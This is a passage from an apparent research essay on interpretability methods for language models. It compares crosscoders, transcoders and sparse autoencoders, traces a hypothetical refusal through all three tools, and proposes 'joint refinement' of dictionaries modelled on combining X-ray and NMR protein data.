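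The score $\Delta$ identified the features that mattered in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the standard one. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-scoring half of 3,176 features closed 50% of the early gap, and the lower-scoring half closed only 6%. For the standard crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower. Ranking the standard crosscoder's features by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the standard crosscoder had captured much of the difference, but $\Delta$ had failed to identify which features carried it.

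Much of what chat training changed is still missing from both dictionaries. Over whole responses, the chat model's reconstruction errors closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. The method also doesn't show whether a chat-only feature is new or is an old one that now activates on different inputs.

### When a comparison constrains an explanation

Sherman's levels separate how a behavior arose from what triggers it. A crosscoder that compares a base model with its chat version addresses something like the first question, and an attribution graph addresses the second. Mitchell objected to isolationism on the grounds that processes at different levels interact.

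Training and computation also interact during training, because the model's outputs determine how its weights change. Once training stops, the influence runs only from training to computation. Everything training did to the model is now in its weights, so an isolationist would at least be right that a complete account of how the weights produce an output doesn't need the base model.

The comparison is needed to explain why the chat model refuses a request that the base model would have answered. Both models may need a burglary feature to process a request about breaking into a house. If the feature is equally active in both and has the same effects, it can't account for the difference, however important it is in the chat model's graph. The explanation has to include something that chat training changed and that affects the response to this prompt.

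A comparison also limits explanations of a feature's origin. If Latent Scaling shows that a refusal feature is present in the base model, then chat training did not create it. An explanation that got this origin wrong could still be right about what the feature does now.

The comparison can matter even to someone with no interest in training, because researchers often use a dictionary trained on one model to interpret another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to interpret refusals by the chat version. It includes checks of how well the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations. But the average reconstruction could be good even if the SAE lacks a few features that chat training added, and a study of refusal may need those features. A crosscoder could show whether such features exist.

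### One refusal through three tools

No published study seems to trace a refusal with all three tools, so the example below is hypothetical, though it draws on published results for some steps. Someone asks a chat model how to break into a neighbor's house, and the model begins its reply with "Sorry". The goal is to explain the difference between the scores the model gives "Sorry" and "Here" as the first token of its reply.

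The researcher starts with a BatchTopK crosscoder to find features that chat training changed. Minder and colleagues found several that relate to refusal. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates strongly on a message expressing dislike of French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb. The feature for harmful instructions is the natural candidate for the burglary request.

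That feature can't simply become a node in a graph of the chat model, because the crosscoder computes the feature's activation from both models, and nothing in the base model helps cause the chat model's refusal. The researcher can, however, use the feature's chat decoder vector as a direction and measure how much of the chat model's residual stream lies along it.

This measurement can be the endpoint of a transcoder graph. Lindsey and colleagues list graphs that explain a feature's activation or a similar reading, rather than an output score, as an open direction for research. The calculation is nearly the same as for an edge between two features. If $v$ is the chat direction scaled to length one and $h$ is the stream at the chosen layer and position, then

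$$v\cdot h=\sum_s z_s\sum_{\ell} v^{\top}J_\ell\,w^{\ell}_{\text{dec},s}$$

where $s$ ranges over the transcoder features, tokens and errors that reach that point, and $J_\ell$ again stands for the paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. (For tokens and errors, the vector they add to the stream takes the place of $z_s w^{\ell}_{\text{dec},s}$.) Suppose the total is 5, of which features for burglary supply 3, features for requests for instructions supply 1, and errors supply 1. On the same prompt, the base model's stream has a value of only 1 along this direction.

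An SAE can then read the state at a later layer, just before the reply begins. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs at such a position and looks for refusal features by comparing how often each feature fires on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless ones that it answered. This comparison finds features that correlate with refusal, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

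To connect the steps, the researcher extends the graph from the crosscoder direction to the SAE's refusal feature. Suppose each unit along the direction adds 0.5 to that feature, as long as the transcoder features in between stay active. The refusal feature has a value of 3 and a threshold of 1.5. Changing the direction's value from 5 to the base model's 1 should lower the feature by 2, to 1.0. That is below the threshold, so the graph predicts that this change alone will switch the feature off.

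| Tool | What it contributes | Connection to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder of base and chat models | A direction that chat training strengthened | The graph explains the chat model's value along this direction |
| Transcoder graph of the chat model | The words and features that produced this value on the prompt | Edges lead from the direction to the SAE's refusal feature |
| SAE just before the reply | The state in which the refusal shows | Removing the refusal feature should lower the score of "Sorry" |

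The test is to make the change in the original chat model, allow attention to change in response, and measure both the refusal feature and the difference between "Sorry" and "Here". If the feature switches off but the model still outputs "Sorry", the SAE feature is a sign of refusal and not its cause. If the feature stays on, the link between the crosscoder and the SAE is wrong or incomplete.

Similar tests have worked for refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits Arditi and colleagues with finding a single direction that can steer a model toward or away from refusing. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) tests a circuit that feeds such a direction. Disabling the circuit made the model much less likely to refuse, and restoring only the value along the direction at one layer brought back most of the circuit's effect on refusal. This supports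 the links from circuit to state and from state to output, though the paper doesn't claim that all refusal depends on one direction.

### Where the refusal case would be weakest

Counting each contribution once is fairly easy here, because the tokens, transcoder features and errors are the sources, while the crosscoder direction and the SAE feature both describe the stream they produce. Keeping the analysis to one behavior takes more care. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* finds that the refusal direction in its Qwen model combines features for hedging, politeness, official-sounding language and apology. Only one of these features produces the opening token, which carries the causal effect. An explanation of why the model says "Sorry" may therefore explain little about the rest of the reply.

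The combined analysis could also leave a lot unexplained. A transcoder graph has error nodes, the SAE has reconstruction error, and the crosscoder misses much of the difference between the models. The researcher can at least measure these gaps on the prompt and report them.

Representing interactions would probably be the hardest requirement to meet, because of attention. Minder and colleagues found that about 40% of their BatchTopK chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. They also gave the chat model's later layers the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own only at these markers. This closed as much of the gap between the two models as the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more.

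The markers are the same in every conversation, so any information about burglary at the last marker must have come from the request through attention heads. Chat training may have changed some heads so that they attend from that marker to signs of harm in the request. A graph with frozen attention could therefore miss the change that makes the model refuse. QK attribution could help, but the researcher would need to combine it with the transcoder graph without letting the errors accumulate.

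### Models with all three dictionaries

The most complete public collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every size has SAEs and transcoders for all layers and a crosscoder that covers four layers. Only the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, also have cross-layer transcoders. All the dictionaries come in versions for the base and chat models. Google's download page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, lists SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders.

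These crosscoders compare layers of one model, though, and the refusal case needs one that compares the base model with the chat model, which someone would have to train. Minder and colleagues have released such crosscoders for Gemma 2 (2B), which also has public SAEs and transcoders. But the public transcoders seem to be for the base model, so a researcher would have to train new ones on the chat model or show that the existing ones also work on it.

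Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without a skip connection, which predicts part of the MLP's output from its input without using any features. On a prompt about a "National Data Authority", McDougall and colleagues needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence when they included the skip connection. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that the skip connection lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score. Transcoders without one are simpler to use in a combined analysis, because the graph has one less route to represent.

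The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 also share an origin. McDougall and colleagues initialized the chat models' SAEs from the base models' SAEs, and each crosscoder from single-layer SAEs, leaving out features that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer. In the crosscoder they examined, the decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training. The shared origin makes corresponding features easier to find, but it also makes agreement between the dictionaries less informative. A crosscoder feature may match an SAE feature because both describe something in the network, or because the crosscoder feature began as a copy of the SAE feature.

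## Using one dictionary to correct another

If two dictionaries give different accounts of the same activation, a researcher who knows how each tends to go wrong may be able to correct both. Protein scientists do this with X-ray crystallography and NMR, which gave dissimilar structures, on average, for 109 nearly identical proteins. Mitchell uses their procedure, joint refinement, as her example of integrating methods that measure the same thing.

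### Joint refinement of proteins

X-ray crystallography detects signals from electron clouds, and NMR detects signals from atomic nuclei. The protein is also in a different state, because researchers have to crystallize it for X-rays but keep it in solution for NMR. Parts of a protein can form sheets, and Mitchell points out that a crystal holds these in place, so atoms on one sheet give the same X-ray signal as atoms on two different sheets. In solution the sheets move independently, so NMR can distinguish the two cases.

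According to the review *Integrative Approaches in Structural Biology*, X-ray data mainly reflect a molecule's overall shape, while some NMR measurements give precise local details. The review warns that not every disagreement between the methods is significant, because crystallography locates hydrogen atoms poorly.

Each method's data fit a range of possible structures. In joint refinement, researchers first correct for differences they can attribute to known biases, such as the effects of crystallization, and then look for structures that fit both sets of data. Suppose the X-ray data allow an angle of 20 to 40 degrees between two parts of a protein, and the NMR data allow 35 to 60. Only 35 to 40 degrees fits both. This range is narrower than either original range, which is why Mitchell thinks the joint result can be more accurate than the result of either method alone.

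If the two sets don't overlap, she concludes that the correct structure could be in either set or in neither, but not in both. The researchers are then less certain than they were with one method. Her conclusion assumes that the protein has the same structure in both experiments, which may be false. *Simultaneous use of solution NMR and X-ray data in REFMAC5* notes that joint refinement can also reveal real differences between a protein in a crystal and in solution. In that case, each set could contain the correct structure for a different state.

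The program adjusts one model to fit both kinds of data rather than literally intersecting two sets. *Overview of refinement procedures within REFMAC5* explains that researchers have to tune the weight of the NMR data so that it doesn't spoil the fit to the X-ray data. In one case, a complex of two proteins and a piece of RNA, the original X-ray model disagreed with the NMR data far more than is acceptable. The result therefore depends partly on how much the researchers trust each method.

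Some proteins need little correction. *NMR structure of the protein NP_247299.1* reports that the two methods found virtually the same core. To check whether software caused the few remaining differences, the researchers recalculated both structures with the same NMR program, using distances between atoms measured in the finished structures.

### The same procedure for one MLP

Joint refinement requires two methods that describe the same thing. An SAE on an MLP's output and a transcoder on that MLP meet this condition, because both break the same output vector into features. An SAE on the residual stream and the same transcoder do not, since the stream contains more than one MLP's output.

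In a constructed example, an MLP outputs the vector $(1,1)$ on a prompt about Lyon. The SAE has one active feature, "French city", which writes $(1,1)$. The transcoder has two active features, "France" and "city", which write $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respectively. Both dictionaries reconstruct the output perfectly, but the SAE's decomposition implies that the MLP computes one thing, while the transcoder's implies that it computes two.

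A single trained dictionary gives only one explanation, so the researcher trains several of each kind, with different random seeds and sizes, to find out which explanations each method allows. For example, some of the SAEs might have the merged "French city" feature and others might have separate features for France and for cities, while all the transcoders have separate features for the two.

The researcher then allows for known biases. Because of the sparsity penalty, both methods tend to merge features that often occur together. This is a reason to discount the merged feature, and it makes the separate features more credible because training produced them despite the penalty. Separate features are also the only explanation consistent with both methods, so the researcher keeps that explanation.

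The procedure would end there for a protein, but with a network the researcher can remove the information about France from the MLP's input, ideally using a direction that comes from neither dictionary, and run the original MLP. If the output changes to $(0,1)$, the MLP computes the two parts separately. If it drops to $(0,0)$, the MLP responds only to the combination, and the merged feature was correct. The overlap between two dictionaries is therefore a hypothesis, and the result of the intervention decides whether to accept it.

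The rule of keeping only what overlaps applies to whole explanations, not to individual features. If one account of a behavior uses features A and B and another uses B and C, an account that uses only B may be worse than either.

### What changes when researchers retrain an SAE

Deulofeu and Suárez describe joint refinement as attributing incompatible data to the instruments' biases. Anyone could explain away a disagreement this way, so the method is only as reliable as the independent evidence for each bias. For dictionaries, much of that evidence comes from retraining them.

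Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 (8B), the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

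Some unshared features are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it accurately predicted where it would activate. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement between dictionaries fell with size and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more with each other than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

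A larger dictionary can capture what a smaller one misses, but its features are not basic units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE by adding information it had missed, while others could replace features it already had. In a second experiment, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE often broke that SAE's features down into combinations of features from a smaller SAE.

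The chosen dictionary size therefore helps determine whether an explanation mentions one broad feature or several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. Another known bias is absorption, as when the "short" feature kept the letter S feature from activating. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs, but the available test was designed mostly for residual stream SAEs and may not work for MLPs.

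Some of the dependence on seeds may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. They also tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs, much as two grids laid over a field at different angles cover the same ground even though none of their lines match.

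This suggests that joint refinement should compare whole subspaces where individual features are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from several runs and used them to build more stable SAEs without losing explained variance. They included features that only some of the runs had found, which fits the evidence that a single run misses interpretable features.

The usual threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is also quite loose. Two directions with that similarity are about 46 degrees apart, and either one captures only about half of the other's squared length ($0.7^2=0.49$). *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses 0.7, but calls a feature stable only if it has a match in every other run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also comparing how removing each feature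 of a matched pair changes the network's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed such a test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. For joint refinement, comparing these effects as well is better than comparing direction alone.

### Transcoders and neurons

Per-layer transcoders depend on the random seed too. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one MLP of Gemma 3 (4B) and looked for features that recurred in both runs, again with a threshold of 0.7:

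| Features in each transcoder | Features that recur | Share of the dictionary | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

A dictionary about thirty times larger had only a little over twice as many recurring features. At most dictionary sizes, more than half of these features were close copies of single neurons, the units that transcoders were supposed to improve on.

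The features that match neurons also account for most of the transcoder's mechanistic faithfulness, at least for small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to slight changes in their input, and found a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone scored about the same, while the others scored only about 0.05. In one of the two training setups, many of these other features had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

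A researcher who refines a transcoder's account should therefore be more suspicious of features that match no neuron, though discarding them all would be too strict. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, transcoders had a feature that fired on the phrase. Single neurons almost never did. Another type of transcoder had many recurring features that matched no neuron, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study.

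Their work on addition comes closest to an actual joint refinement. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 (8B) to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features in three public transcoders that matched these neurons. Removing those features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. A second group of features wrote to the same part of the MLP's output but had no strong effect. The researchers therefore kept what the two descriptions had in common and regarded the second group as an artifact of the transcoders' training.

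Transcoders can also help correct interpretations of neurons. When Gemma 3 (4B) translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons each, and some of these features isolated the color. On text where such a feature was active, the neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from those for its unrelated uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, researchers can use neurons to help identify artifacts in a transcoder and use a transcoder to help separate a neuron's meanings.

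### SAEs and transcoders under equal conditions

Neither case involved an SAE. *DifFRACT* includes a controlled comparison of SAEs and transcoders in FLUX.1, an image generator that processes text and images in separate streams. At three depths in each stream, the researchers trained three SAEs on an MLP's output and three transcoders for the same MLP, all with the same architecture and training setup. At all six locations, the transcoders had similar or slightly lower error for the same number of active features, even though an SAE's input is the vector it has to reconstruct.

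The researchers compared features only among transcoders at different depths. In the image stream, early features respond to edges and colors, middle ones to objects, reflections and shadows, and late ones to the composition of the scene. The researchers did not match SAE features to transcoder features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two methods found the same ones. Similar errors don't show that they did, because two quite different dictionaries in the Lyon example both had zero error.

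Another of their experiments tested whether causal information helps to select features better than activations alone. When asked for a white stop sign, for example, the model tends to draw a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others, which they chose in several ways. Choosing features that often fired together with the red one, which is also possible with an SAE, gave the requested color in 76.7% of images. Choosing them from an attribution graph gave it in 82.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in only 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the features that fired together. All the features came from transcoders, so the experiment compared ways of selecting features and provides little evidence about which dictionary is better.

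In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) checked SAEs and transcoders against known vectors. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and designed its MLPs so that only 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at a time. Each MLP's output is therefore exactly the sum of eight known vectors. On average, the closest transcoder feature had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with a neuron's output vector, compared with 0.465 for the closest SAE feature. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also about a quarter of the SAE's.

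Researchers can use a model like this to calibrate their dictionaries, as one might test a thermometer in ice water. The test favors the transcoder because it has the same form as the MLP it imitates. Ordinary MLPs are built differently, so the gap may not be the same size for them. The score of 0.709 also suggests that transcoders distort many features even when their assumptions are true.

### How much agreement is worth

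Mitchell argues that agreement between methods supports a claim about what is real if the methods are "substantially different, if not strictly independent". X-ray crystallography and NMR meet this condition fairly well because they rely on different parts of physics. But an SAE and a transcoder are usually trained on the same text, with the same preference for few active features, and both rely on the assumption that features are directions. They also share a target if both are trained to reproduce the same MLP output.

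Suppose that an SAE and a transcoder each wrongly merge a pair of features in 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both wrongly merge the pair in only $0.2\times0.2=4\%$ of cases. But both are trained to keep few features active. If this causes three quarters of each dictionary's mistakes, and always affects both at once, then both wrongly merge the pair in at least 15% of cases, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that the merge is correct.

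Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that all the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. They think this probably helped another group match features between neighboring layers.

Neurons are more independent because they are part of the original network and don't come from dictionary training. When a transcoder starts from random directions and learns a feature that resembles a neuron, the match is informative. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting the encoders at neuron directions, which raised the share of features that at least loosely resemble a neuron from 11% to 92%. That may be a good way to train a transcoder, but a match is then not very informative, because the encoders started at neurons.

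Shi and colleagues describe two other families of methods that could serve as checks. Supervised probes learn from labeled examples to read a named property, such as whether a text is in French, from the network's activations. They don't need a large dictionary, but they can find information that the network never uses. Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights and relies less on how one layer's activations split into directions. Both methods make assumptions, but their mistakes should overlap less with an SAE's mistakes than a transcoder's do.

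### A test of joint refinement

Researchers have used one dictionary to find another's errors. For example, per-layer transcoders pointed to steps that cross-layer transcoders seem to skip, and a second crosscoder avoided the first one's false "chat-only" features. Nobody seems to have tested whether using an SAE and a transcoder to correct each other explains a behavior better than using either alone.

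Such a test could use addition in a model where researchers already know which MLP matters. They would train several SAEs and transcoders on that MLP's output with different seeds, and measure each method's typical errors on the sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues. They could also borrow the software check from the protein study by training an SAE on a transcoder's outputs. The features behind those outputs are known exactly, so if the SAE failed to recover one, researchers could attribute the failure to the SAE rather than to a property of the network.

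The researchers would then write down their corrections and the effects they expect from a set of interventions before running the interventions. They can't use an SAE on the MLP's output to predict the effects of changing the input unless they also assume that the MLP computes each of the SAE's features as a unit. They would have to write down that assumption too, since a failed prediction might be evidence against the assumption rather than the SAE's features.

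The most important comparison is with two dictionaries of the same kind. If an SAE and a transcoder together predict the interventions better than either alone, the improvement could come from averaging out the randomness of training, which two transcoders with different seeds would also do. The result would count as joint refinement only if the mixed pair also beat both a pair of SAEs and a pair of transcoders. Another trial could pair the transcoder with the MLP's neurons. If that pair did better still, the independence of the methods would probably matter more than having a second dictionary.
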